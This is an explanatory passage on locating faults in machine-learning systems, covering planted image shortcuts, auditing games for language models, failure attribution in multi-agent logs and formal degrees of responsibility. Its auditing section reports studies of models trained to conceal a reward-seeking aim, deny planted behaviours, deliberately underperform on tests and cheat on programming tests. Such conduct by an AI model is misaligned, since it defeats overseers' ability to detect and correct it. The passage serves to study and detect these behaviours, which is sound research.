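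$$SC_j=P\big(\hat y(x^{+})=j \;\big|\; \hat y(x)\neq j\big)$$

Here *x*⁺ is the image *x* with the tag added, and *ŷ* is the network's prediction. The score is the chance that adding the tag turns some other prediction into *j*. They called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85 and clean if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. The invented X-ray classifier would score 1, because it gives every patient it reports as healthy a score of 0.2, and a marker raises that to 0.6.

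They then tested both kinds of network on images with the tag and compared the maps with an ideal map showing only the tag. Each cell below gives the similarity for the faulty network first and the clean one second.

| Images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.61 |
| Knees | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
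| Dogs | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but they highlight it almost as much when the network doesn't. For dogs, the plain gradient makes the clean network look more reliant on the tag than the faulty one. So even an engineer who suspects the tag and sees it highlighted has rather weak confirmation. Cropping out the tag and running the network again would give her stronger evidence.

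If none of an engineer's images contains the tag, she has to notice something odd about the maps of ordinary images. On such images, the faulty and clean networks' maps had similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation, which gave 0.64 to 0.75. The paper concludes that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. Its own rule of thumb, though, counts 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so many of the maps did differ. But an engineer with one network has no clean copy to compare it with, and two clean networks trained separately might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in reply that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and offers a measure for comparing types of explainer on this task.

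Concept tests had a similar weakness but raised fewer false alarms. They revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but detected the blur poorly even then. When the researchers tested only the six regions of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would inspect, they could not tell the faulty network's scores from the clean one's.

Detecting a fault is therefore very different from confirming a suspected one. To confirm that a classifier relies on a marker, an engineer can choose images that contain markers and compute the attribution for pneumonia, the class the marker predicts. To detect the fault, she has to come across such an image without knowing why it matters, and then recognise the bright spot as a problem. Adebayo and colleagues think this difference explains a conflict in earlier research, where explanations had often exposed shortcuts that users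 already suspected, but people struggled to find unexpected ones.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model. They told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and left the others uninformed. The task was again to decide whether to recommend a dog classifier, with these median ratings:

| Explanation | Uninformed, clean model | Uninformed, faulty model | Informed, clean model | Informed, faulty model |
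|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who did not know about possible spurious signals, every type of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3. A 3 is the middle of the scale, so these people were undecided, which is not enough to stop a release. The rating fell below 3 only when people knew about these signals and also had the concept test. People who knew about the signals but had no explanation rated the faulty model above the clean one.

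### Auditing games

The fault researchers plant in a language model is usually a habit or an aim, rather than reliance on a patch of an image, and they can train the model to deny having it. In an auditing game, one group plants such a fault and another tries to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that rates its answers during training, and to conceal that aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found it. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), teams had several techniques available, including sparse autoencoders, and identified the aim by inspecting which internal features became active. The 2025 study also introduced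 a method in which an auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal something in its replies may reveal it in the user's message.

Auditors' level of access to the models may matter a great deal. In another game from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only send the models text and read the output failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests. But a game with four teams and one planted aim is a very small experiment, and no one who knows the answer can play it again.

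Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour they made four versions of the target model, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess, for 56 models in total. The investigator examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 runs per set. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any of them was right.

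With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0 per cent, uses a second language model to write many varied openings that the target then continues as plain text outside the chat format. When the investigator had to write such openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

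Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity did worse. On the easiest type of target, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On targets with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by more than three points. Steering a model towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the steered model often admitted to bad behaviour it had never learned, which misled the investigator.

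There were individual successes. One model was sceptical of laws to regulate AI. On one version of it, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features about regulation, and 15 of 16 with scaffolded text completion, the best tool overall. Another model cheated on programming tests. The autoencoder showed features about programming contests, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases like this, where a tool shows the right evidence but its user doesn't draw the right conclusion. Similarly, people in the image studies saw a suspicious map and remained undecided.

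The best tools did not need the model's weights. This may help external auditors, who, as *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) observes, generally cannot see inside a model before its release. But the investigator also sampled from an unfinished user message, which the paper classes as non-standard access. An auditor with an ordinary chat window could not do this unless the developer allowed it.

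### Counting false alarms

AuditBench's investigator started with the information that every target had a planted behaviour, and it was not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. A hospital checking a classifier does not know whether the classifier has a fault, and someone has to investigate every wrong guess.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, included clean models and counted the false alarms. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, using a trial of 19,435 patients, and made three faulty copies of each. To plant a fault, they added a term to the model's output:

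$$f'(x)=f(x)+\delta(x)$$

Here *f* is the predicted risk in log-odds. In eight copies, δ was −1 for a small group of patients, such as people over 75 with an irregular heartbeat, so a patient whose predicted risk should have been 50 per cent would get a prediction of 27 per cent. In eight others, δ reversed the effect of a known risk factor. In the last eight, δ made the predicted log-odds jump up or down by one unit at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

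GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could invent patients and see the models' predictions for them, but could not look inside the models. It found the planted fault in 69 of the 72 runs on faulty models. The three runs on each model always agreed, so this amounts to finding the fault in 23 of 24 faulty models. The fault it missed was the weakest of the reversed risk factors.

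Its reports also contained many other complaints. Of the 1,089 that a program could check, 60 per cent failed a test fixed in advance. Most of the failures described something real but small, but 15 per cent of all the checkable complaints described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model. Clean models received an average of 17.3 complaints per run, compared with 10.0 for faulty ones, so a hospital could not have recognised a faulty model by the length of the report.

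The order in which the runs listed problems was more useful. All but one of the runs that found the planted fault listed it first. But 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed at least one problem, and in 11 of those 21 the first problem listed was not in the model.

The instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for but did not mention planted faults. Naming these kinds makes the task easier than detecting an unknown fault, though it is still harder than confirming a particular one. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the three kinds found all 24 planted faults. They acknowledge that their study does not show what the language model would find without being told what kinds of fault to expect.

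### Planted and natural faults

Planted faults are probably easier to find than most natural ones. When every image of one class carries a tag and no other image does, a network learns to depend heavily on the tag. In real hospital data, the tag may be much less closely tied to the class, and the network may rely on it less. The faults Liu and Yang planted were also large, and the only one missed was among the smaller ones.

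How researchers plant a fault also matters. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small language models, each with one of three harmless quirks: stating false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They used several training methods and adjusted the training so that models within each family showed their quirk about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks from the models' internal activity.

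One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activity in words. It led to the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average. The average was only 10.8 per cent for models that had acquired the quirk through altered examples in their original training data, and only 16.3 per cent for models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. Learning from altered original data is closer to how the X-ray classifier learned about markers, since it had no separate training on them after its main training.

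The same tools usually worked best when comparing a model with a version from before the quirk. Someone investigating a natural fault may have no such version, just as the engineer with the tagged X-rays had no clean network. The models in this study were very small and their quirks did not resemble deliberate deception, so the percentages may not carry over to larger systems.

Attempts to plant a fault can also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, requiring each to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may be partly right. The paper's own method worked on all seven, but it uses sets of examples of candidate behaviours, so it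 is better suited to confirming a suspected behaviour than to discovering an unexpected one.

Some planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench's target models were trained to conceal their planted faults, but an X-ray classifier that relies on a marker has had no such training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tries to make planted faults more realistic, using models that answer medical questions. Its measures of realism correlated with audit results, but it does not claim that realism caused the differences in those results.

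*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warned that results from evaluations with planted faults might not transfer to real use. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it remains unclear whether a tool that helps an auditor find planted behaviours in an auditing game would also help with natural ones. A hospital can reasonably use these experiments to rule out a method that misses even a large planted marker. But if a method finds the marker, the hospital still does not know whether that method would detect a scanner code that nobody has thought about.

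## Tracing a failure back to the fault that caused it

A hospital that has collected several of the X-ray classifier's failures will want to know what caused each one. A local explanation of the healthy patient's report shows that the marker raised her score, but not why the classifier responds to markers. A global explanation shows a general tendency, which may have made no difference to a particular patient, such as the woman with old scars. Having both explanations helps only a little, because they describe the trained model and the fault may lie in something that happened before the model existed.

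To link a failure to a fault, an investigator has to ask what would have happened to the same patient without the fault. Let *D* be the training data, *D′* the same data without the suspected fault, and *f* with a subscript the classifier that training on those data produces. She is then claiming that

$$f_D(x)\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad f_{D'}(x)=y$$

If the fault were in the code or the hospital's software, she would change that instead of the data. The second classifier doesn't exist yet, so she can either train it, which may be expensive, or try to estimate what it would have done. Before doing either, she needs to identify a possible fault to test.

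### What the failures have in common

Kästner's slices are groups of images that somebody chose in advance. Error-slice discovery instead starts from the failures and searches for groups of inputs where failures are unusually common. A program can search recorded facts such as the patient's age and hospital, or it can cluster the images by the network's internal activations and list the clusters with the most errors.

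Suppose the classifier makes 40 errors on 1,000 test images, 200 of which have a marker. Thirty errors are false reports of illness in healthy patients with markers, and ten are missed cases in patients without markers whose clouding is too faint to see. The error rate is 15 per cent for images with a marker and 1.25 per cent for the rest, so a search that included markers would put them near the top of its list. It would also show that ten of the errors are unrelated to markers.

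In a system with several learned parts, the feature that failures share may be a component instead of something in the image. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, presented Pandora, a set of tools from Microsoft for describing when a system fails in terms of both its input and its components. It combines observations from people with ones the system generates. They tried it on a program that writes captions for images, where a bad caption might come from the part that recognises objects or the part that writes sentences. Gilpin (2024), in *Accountability Layers*, similarly argues that explaining a single subsystem is not enough when a system has many parts, and proposes having the parts report to one another in a common symbolic language.

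Slicing only finds correlations. The 200 images with markers all come from one hospital, which also has its own scanner and perhaps older patients, so the markers, the scanner or the patients' age could be causing the errors. Slicing also cannot find a fault that is the same in every case. If the hospital's software files every report before a radiologist has seen it, that fault contributes to every needless prescription but doesn't make any group of patients stand out.

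Faults that cause harm only in combination are hard to find for a different reason. If a network misread markers only on underexposed images, and a tenth of the images with markers were underexposed, the overall error rate for markers would look fairly ordinary. The program would have to search pairs of features. With 100 recorded features there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and some of them will have high error rates by chance.

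An investigator can guard against chance by testing the suspected cause on new cases. *ProbeAgent* (2026) does this for language-model agents by turning an explanation of a failure into new tasks that a program can check, then running the same agent on them to see whether the error recurs. It also groups failures by cause.

### Which training images drove the output

Once the marker is under suspicion, the investigator may want to know which training images gave it its weight. Data attribution methods start from a simple counterfactual, in which developers leave out one training example, train again and see how the score changes:

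$$\Delta_i(x)=s(x;\theta_D)-s(x;\theta_{D\setminus\{i\}})$$

Here *s* is the score for patient *x*, and θ is the weights after training with or without example *i*. This requires one training run per example. At an hour per run, one machine would take about 18 years to get through the 158,323 radiographs that Zech and colleagues used.

Influence functions estimate the change without retraining:

$$\Delta_i(x)\approx-\frac1n\,\nabla_\theta s(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z_i)$$

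The last factor is the gradient of the loss on training example *z*, which gives the direction in which that example pushes the weights. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over all *n* examples, and it determines how far the weights move before the other examples offset that push. The first gradient converts the movement into a change in this patient's score. *H* has a row and a column for every weight, so it has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, and in practice people approximate it.

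Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, point out that most data attribution methods describe the average model expected from a dataset, while an investigator needs to explain one particular model that failed. These methods often also assume that training has converged, that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), or that the order of the examples makes no difference. Some later methods drop some of these assumptions and follow the sequence of updates that produced the model.

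Even an exact calculation of each image's effect can understate the effect of the marker, because the classifier learned the same thing from many images. Suppose 95 of 100 training patients with markers are ill, and a very simple classifier uses that share as its estimate of the risk. Leaving out one ill patient lowers the estimate only from 95 per cent to 94.9 per cent, so an investigator looking for one decisive image would conclude that there wasn't one. The effects of all 95 ill patients, calculated one at a time, add up to about five percentage points, but leaving all of them out together lowers the estimate to zero.

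The ranking may still be useful, since the top images might all contain markers. But somebody has to notice the shared markers, and in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw the most influential training images remained undecided about the faulty model.

### Which stage of training

Developers often train a model in stages, for example on general photographs, then on X-rays from a large archive and then on one hospital's images. Different teams or companies may carry out the stages. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask how the model would behave if the updates from one stage had not occurred. They define the effect of a stage *S* as

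$$\tau_S=\gamma(x,\theta_K)-\gamma(x,\theta_K(0_S))$$

where γ measures performance on the input *x*, θ with subscript *K* is the set of weights after the last of *K* updates, and 0 with subscript *S* marks the imaginary run that skips the stage. A positive effect means that the stage helped.

To avoid retraining, the method estimates the effect of a stage from records of the original run. It takes the change that each update made to the weights, calculates how later updates would have shrunk or enlarged that change, and multiplies the result by the gradient of the performance measure. The estimate for a stage is the sum of these products over its updates. The calculation includes the learning rate, momentum (which carries part of one update into the next) and weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero).

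Suppose the stage that used images from the hospital with the marker raised the marker's weight by 0.4, and each of ten later updates undid a tenth of what remained of that increase. The remaining effect on the weight is 0.4 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.14. If γ is the score, the stage's effect on γ is also about 0.14 for any patient with a marker, and zero for a patient without one.

In a real network, the run that skips a stage gradually drifts away from the recorded run, and the estimate gets worse. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the error:

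$$\text{error}\le C\,D^2\,e^{2\eta\Lambda m}$$

*D* is the total size of the changes the stage made, η the largest learning rate, Λ a measure of how unstable training is, *m* the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training, and *C* a constant that depends on the loss and the performance measure. Because *m* is in the exponent, the guarantee is weakest for the earliest stages, and the first stage is often the longest.

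The researchers checked the estimates by retraining without the stage. On handwritten digits, the correlation between estimated and actual effects averaged 0.95. For models trained in three stages on chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, the correlations were 0.93, 0.98 and 0.74. For photographs of faces, they were 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84. A high correlation shows that the method ranks the effects on different test images well, though its estimates of their sizes may be inaccurate.

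Researchers looked for the origin of a spurious correlation in a model trained to detect blond hair. In a collection of celebrity photographs, blond hair is correlated with gender, so such a model can learn to rely on gender. They divided training into ten stages, estimated how much each one helped the model predict gender, and retrained without the two that helped most. The log-likelihood of the gender label fell by 0.113, which means the model gave that label roughly 11 per cent less probability. Skipping the stage with the most negative effect raised the log-likelihood by 0.086. The estimates identified the right stages, but the researchers first had to name gender as the suspect.

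The method needs a record of the updates, the optimiser's internal state and the training settings, which an outside investigator may not be able to get. For very large models, the estimates may also take too much computation. The fault also has to be concentrated in part of the training. When Zhang and colleagues scattered deliberately corrupted images evenly through training, their method was worse at identifying which batches contained them. Developers ordinarily shuffle their images, so X-rays with markers would end up in nearly every batch, and no stretch of training would stand out.

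Two stages may also produce a fault jointly. Suppose an early stage taught the network to detect small metal objects, and a later stage, too short to build such a detector itself, linked the detector to pneumonia. Skipping either stage, or both, would lower the healthy patient's score by 0.4. It is therefore correct to say that each stage on its own has an effect of 0.4, but treating the two effects as shares of the blame would count the same harm twice.

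It also matters that the comparison is with a run without the stage. The developers of the later stage could hardly have left it out, because the network could not diagnose anything without it. They would want to know what would have happened if they had used better images.

### Repairing the fault and running again

The most direct test is to remove the suspected fault and train again. Suppose the developers mask the markers in all the training images and that retraining leaves the classifier's other two numbers as they were. The score is now 0.2 + 0.3*L*:

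| Patient | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, marker | 0.6 | 0.2 | False report gone |
| Ill, clouding too faint to see, no marker | 0.2 | 0.2 | Still missed |
| No pneumonia, old scars, marker | 0.9 | 0.5 | Still wrongly reported ill |
| Ill, clouding too faint to see, marker | 0.6 | 0.2 | Newly missed |

The test confirms that the healthy patient's false report and the other patient's missed diagnosis have different causes, although each counts as one error in the accuracy figures.

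The patient with old scars shows how the test can mislead. Her report is still wrong after the markers are gone, so the marker fault seems to have had no part in it. If the developers instead taught the original classifier to tell scars from pneumonia, she would score 0.6 because of the marker and still be reported as ill, so the scar fault would seem to have had no part in it either. Her report is correct only when both faults are repaired.

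When two faults are each necessary for a failure, the test instead identifies both as causes. The healthy patient received antibiotics because the classifier was wrong and the hospital's software filed the report unchecked. Masking the markers would have prevented the prescription, and so would a radiologist's check. The software's supplier and the classifier's developers could each apply the test to the other's fault and truthfully report that it caused the harm. Dividing the harm between them would require a numerical degree of responsibility, which the test does not provide.

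Retraining a real network is also more complicated than changing a formula. If the developers put a grey rectangle only on the images that have markers, the rectangle becomes a new marker, so they have to cover the same area in every image. If a scanner code always accompanies the marker, the new network may learn the code instead and make the same false report, even though the old network did rely on the marker. Because two training runs can differ by chance, one successful retraining is weak evidence. The developers should train several networks with the markers and several without, and compare how often the networks in each group get the patient wrong.

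### Naming the agent and the step

Many AI systems now consist of several language-model agents that pass work to one another. When one of these systems fails, its developers have a log of what every agent wrote and did. Automated failure attribution means giving this log to another language model, the judge, and asking which agent caused the failure and at which step.

Much of the research uses Who&When, a 2025 collection that Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. It has 184 failed runs on questions that require research, often on the web. Of these, 126 come from teams that the CaptainAgent system assembled automatically. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs four agents that browse, read files, write code and run commands. For every run, people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step,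 the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

Who&When compares three methods. The judge could read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it found the decisive error, or repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for naming the agent and 14.2 per cent for naming the step. A typical CaptainAgent run has about ten steps, so picking one at random would be right about 10 per cent of the time.

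Later methods improved on this. *AgenTracer* trained a small judge on failures produced by altering runs, and reports beating much larger models on Who&When by up to 18.18 per cent. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, had the judge first narrow down which part of the log to examine, which improved step accuracy by up to 24.27 per cent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When among the methods it compares, but notes that every method is still much worse at naming the step than at naming the agent.

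Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable answers. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they thought had led to the failure in 289 failed runs, without being told what a correct strategy would look like. They disagreed about the step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might see nothing wrong with starting by writing code. The paper concludes that language models are better at this task than earlier results suggested, because a benchmark with one right answer per run counts other reasonable answers as wrong.

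How much annotators disagree depends a good deal on the question they are asked, though. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) looked for the earliest mistake responsible for the final failure, ignoring mistakes that the agent later repaired. Their agreement was 0.91 on customer-service tasks and 0.67 on longer programming tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People can evidently agree on a convention for choosing one step, but their agreement doesn't show that the chosen step was the only cause.

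Suppose one agent misreads an X-ray and reports pneumonia, and a second agent, which is supposed to check the report against the blood tests, approves it without looking at them. Correcting either step would have kept the patient from being given antibiotics. By definition, the decisive step is the first agent's, only because it came earlier. If instead two agents had each made a false report, and either report had been enough for the system to prescribe antibiotics, correcting one step alone would have changed nothing, so no step would meet the definition.

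Such cases may be common. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. In 34 of the 95, they found a second, causally independent fault that also led to the failure. In 37 of the 88, they placed the origin of the failure earlier than the human label did, usually because the plan already contained a wrong assumption that the labelled step followed. A language model did the annotation, and nobody has yet compared its records with those of human annotators, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

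### Known causes and executed reruns

Creating failures deliberately makes their labels more certain. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly, injecting an error at one step and letting the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset includes only runs in which the injected error turned success into failure. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but every failure has a single cause by design, so these runs cannot be used to test how well a judge handles several faults at once.

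The injected errors also leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-counting classifier to score each step without seeing the others. In the two systems that record the agents' reasoning, it found the faulty step in 95 to 100 per cent of runs. In one such error, an agent states that a book is ready to be put away when an earlier step records that it was not there. The classifier cannot compare steps to find that contradiction, so it must have relied on something else in the wording.

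In one of the systems, the reasoning also stopped right after the injected error. Judges trained on that system's labels were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 58.8 per cent for GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model without this training. The trained judges had, in effect, learned to find the error by looking for where the reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, the trained judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by about four.

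On a different collection, a word classifier scored 65.7 per cent on injected errors, compared with 48.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, but on natural failures it scored 20.0 per cent, compared with 54.5 per cent for GPT-4.1. Most of the natural failures came from a different kind of task, so the difference is not entirely due to injection. Still, developers who want to debug natural failures should not choose a judge by its score on injected ones.

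Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a judge that only reads a log, without testing anything, cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want investigators to restore the system to a point mid-run, change only the suspected part of the history, and let the same agent continue. DoVer, a method described in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026), already does something like this by modifying an intermediate state and checking whether the failure goes away.

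A system restored to an earlier state may not behave as it did in the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each one five times. The five copies of each state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. This happened because the snapshots had not saved the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final grade was the same in all cases, and a fixed script made the decisions instead of a language model, so it is unclear how often this problem would lead someone to blame the wrong step.

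Where to restart also matters. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan, a task description or a rule about when to stop, and restarting from that state would have repeated it.

### Ruling out the evaluator and the environment

An investigator should check that an agent failed before asking which one did. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners, and concludes that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. A weakness in the task, the environment or the checking program can invalidate every conclusion that depends on it. Jarmak distinguishes between whether the checking program ran properly on the intended piece of work and whether it can tell acceptable work from unacceptable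 work. A program that ran properly may still reject correct answers.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs and set aside 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

Wang and colleagues noticed that many Magentic-One runs in Who&When ended the same way. The model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, the program crashed, and the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A text search found this crash in 26 of the 58 runs, and 25 of those ended with such an answer. In 21 of those 25, the human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator. Their labels could still be partly right, because an agent may have already ruined the run before the filter rejected the request. But a judge that agrees with the labels is scored as correct even if it doesn't notice the crash.

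The same precaution applies to the X-ray classifier. If a clerk filed the wrong diagnosis in the archive, a comparison with the archive will count the classifier's correct diagnosis as a failure, and retraining the classifier will not reveal the cause.

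## Measuring how far each cause is responsible

An investigator learns nothing by removing one fault at a time when either of two faults was enough to cause the harm, as with the patient who had both old scars and a marker. People's decisions can combine in the same way. Suppose the data team left the markers in the training images, and the company could release the classifier once either of two reviewers approved it. Both approved it at the same meeting, and the healthy patient later received her false report. If only one reviewer had refused, the company could still have released the classifier on the other's approval, but the patient would have been safe if both had refused.

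### Actual causation

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains a definition of causation that he and Judea Pearl developed for such cases. An investigator begins with a structural model, which lists the relevant variables and gives an equation for each one that depends on others. Let *D* = 1 if the data team left the markers in, *R*₁ and *R*₂ = 1 if the reviewers approved, and *H* = 1 if the patient was harmed:

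$$H=\min\big(D,\ \max(R_1,R_2)\big)$$

Harm requires the markers and at least one approval. To find out what would have happened if someone had acted differently, the investigator changes that person's variable and recalculates *H*.

Under the ordinary "but-for" test, an event is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern and Pearl let the investigator change other variables first and then check whether the outcome depends on the suspected cause. If she sets *R*₂ to 0, the harm depends on *R*₁, so the first reviewer's approval is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second's. The data team's decision is a cause even if she changes no other variables.

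Three conditions keep this from making almost everything a cause. The suspected cause and the outcome must both have happened. The cause must have no unnecessary parts, so "approving the release and sneezing" does not qualify. Finally, the outcome must still occur when the investigator keeps the cause in place and makes her other changes, even if she resets any of the steps between cause and outcome to what actually happened.

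The last condition deals with cases where one possible cause takes effect before another can. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it before Billy's arrives. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Billy's throw. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if the investigator holds that fact fixed, his throw would not break the bottle even without Suzy's, so it is not a cause. Similarly, if the company had released the classifier on Monday after one approval and the other reviewer had approved it on Tuesday, only Monday's approval would be a cause. The model would then need a variable for which approval triggered the release, because with only the equation above, both approvals count as causes.

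Under the NESS test that Porter and colleagues suggest, both reviewers are also causes, since either approval was sufficient together with the markers. Halpern objects that the test lacks a definition of "sufficient". If someone drinks poisoned tea but a gunman kills her before the poison works, the poison and her drinking it still look sufficient for her death.

### The degree of responsibility

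So far the data team and both reviewers are simply causes, with nothing to distinguish them. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give each cause a degree of responsibility:

$$\text{degree}=\frac{1}{N+1}$$

*N* is the smallest number of other variables that the investigator has to change before the outcome depends on this cause. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. For the data team *N* = 0, so its degree is 1. For each reviewer, the other reviewer has to refuse first, so *N* = 1 and the degree is 1/2.

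These degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of the blame. If the patient lost £10,000 and everyone paid that amount multiplied by their degree, she would receive £20,000. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six who voted for the winner has a degree of 1.

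The number measures how close a cause came to being decisive, and Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also suggest using it to measure fault tolerance, since the outcome depends directly on any component with a degree of 1. It works less well as a measure of responsibility. If the company appointed eight more reviewers and all ten approved the release, each one's degree would fall to 1/10, even though each had done the job just as badly. Chockler and Halpern point out that American tort law often does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because there was another, and the injured person may be able to recover the full amount from either.

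Halpern calls the formula naive and mentions alternatives, such as 1/2ᴺ, which would give each of the ten reviewers 1/512. He cites some evidence that people's judgments of responsibility roughly match the original formula, but later experiments suggest that people also consider how many different ways there are to make a cause decisive.

The formula also ignores how much each person contributed. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a porch that can hold 999 pounds collapses under 900 pounds of garbage from one person and 100 from another. Chockler and Halpern give each person a degree of 1/2 and propose weighting the variables so that the larger load counts for more. But the porch would have held if either load had been missing, so their definition gives each person a degree of 1, with or without the weights. The weights would help if the porch could hold only 99 pounds, because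 either load alone would then break it. The two people would get 0.9 and 0.1.

### Blame and belief

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given the person's beliefs before acting:

$$\text{blame}=\sum_{s}\Pr(s)\times\text{degree}(s)$$

The sum covers every situation *s* that the person considered possible. Suppose a reviewer thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that would harm a patient, and was sure her colleague would approve. Her degree of responsibility is 1/2 if there is a flaw and 0 if there isn't, since nobody is then harmed. Her blame is 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05.

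If she had been sure that her colleague would refuse, her blame would have been 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Expecting him to make the same mistake therefore halves her blame, though this may seem a strange excuse.

A person's degree of blame can differ from their degree of responsibility. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

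Suppose the second reviewer approved the release without opening any images, and it never occurred to him that anything could be wrong. He gave a flaw a probability of 0, so his blame is 0. His colleague receives more blame than he does because she considered the risk.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the same problem with a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea of the danger, his blame is 0. But a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure. His blame is high if judged by what he would then have believed. Similarly, suppose anyone who looked at the training images would have thought a harmful flaw 80 per cent likely. The careless reviewer's blame is then 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4, still assuming that he expected his colleague to approve.

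The formula works with either set of beliefs, so someone has to choose which to use. Halpern thinks a person's actual beliefs matter for questions of intent, and that the beliefs they should have had may suit questions of liability better. But to work out what the reviewer should have believed, an investigator has to know whether the reviewer's job included opening the images and whether he had time to open them.

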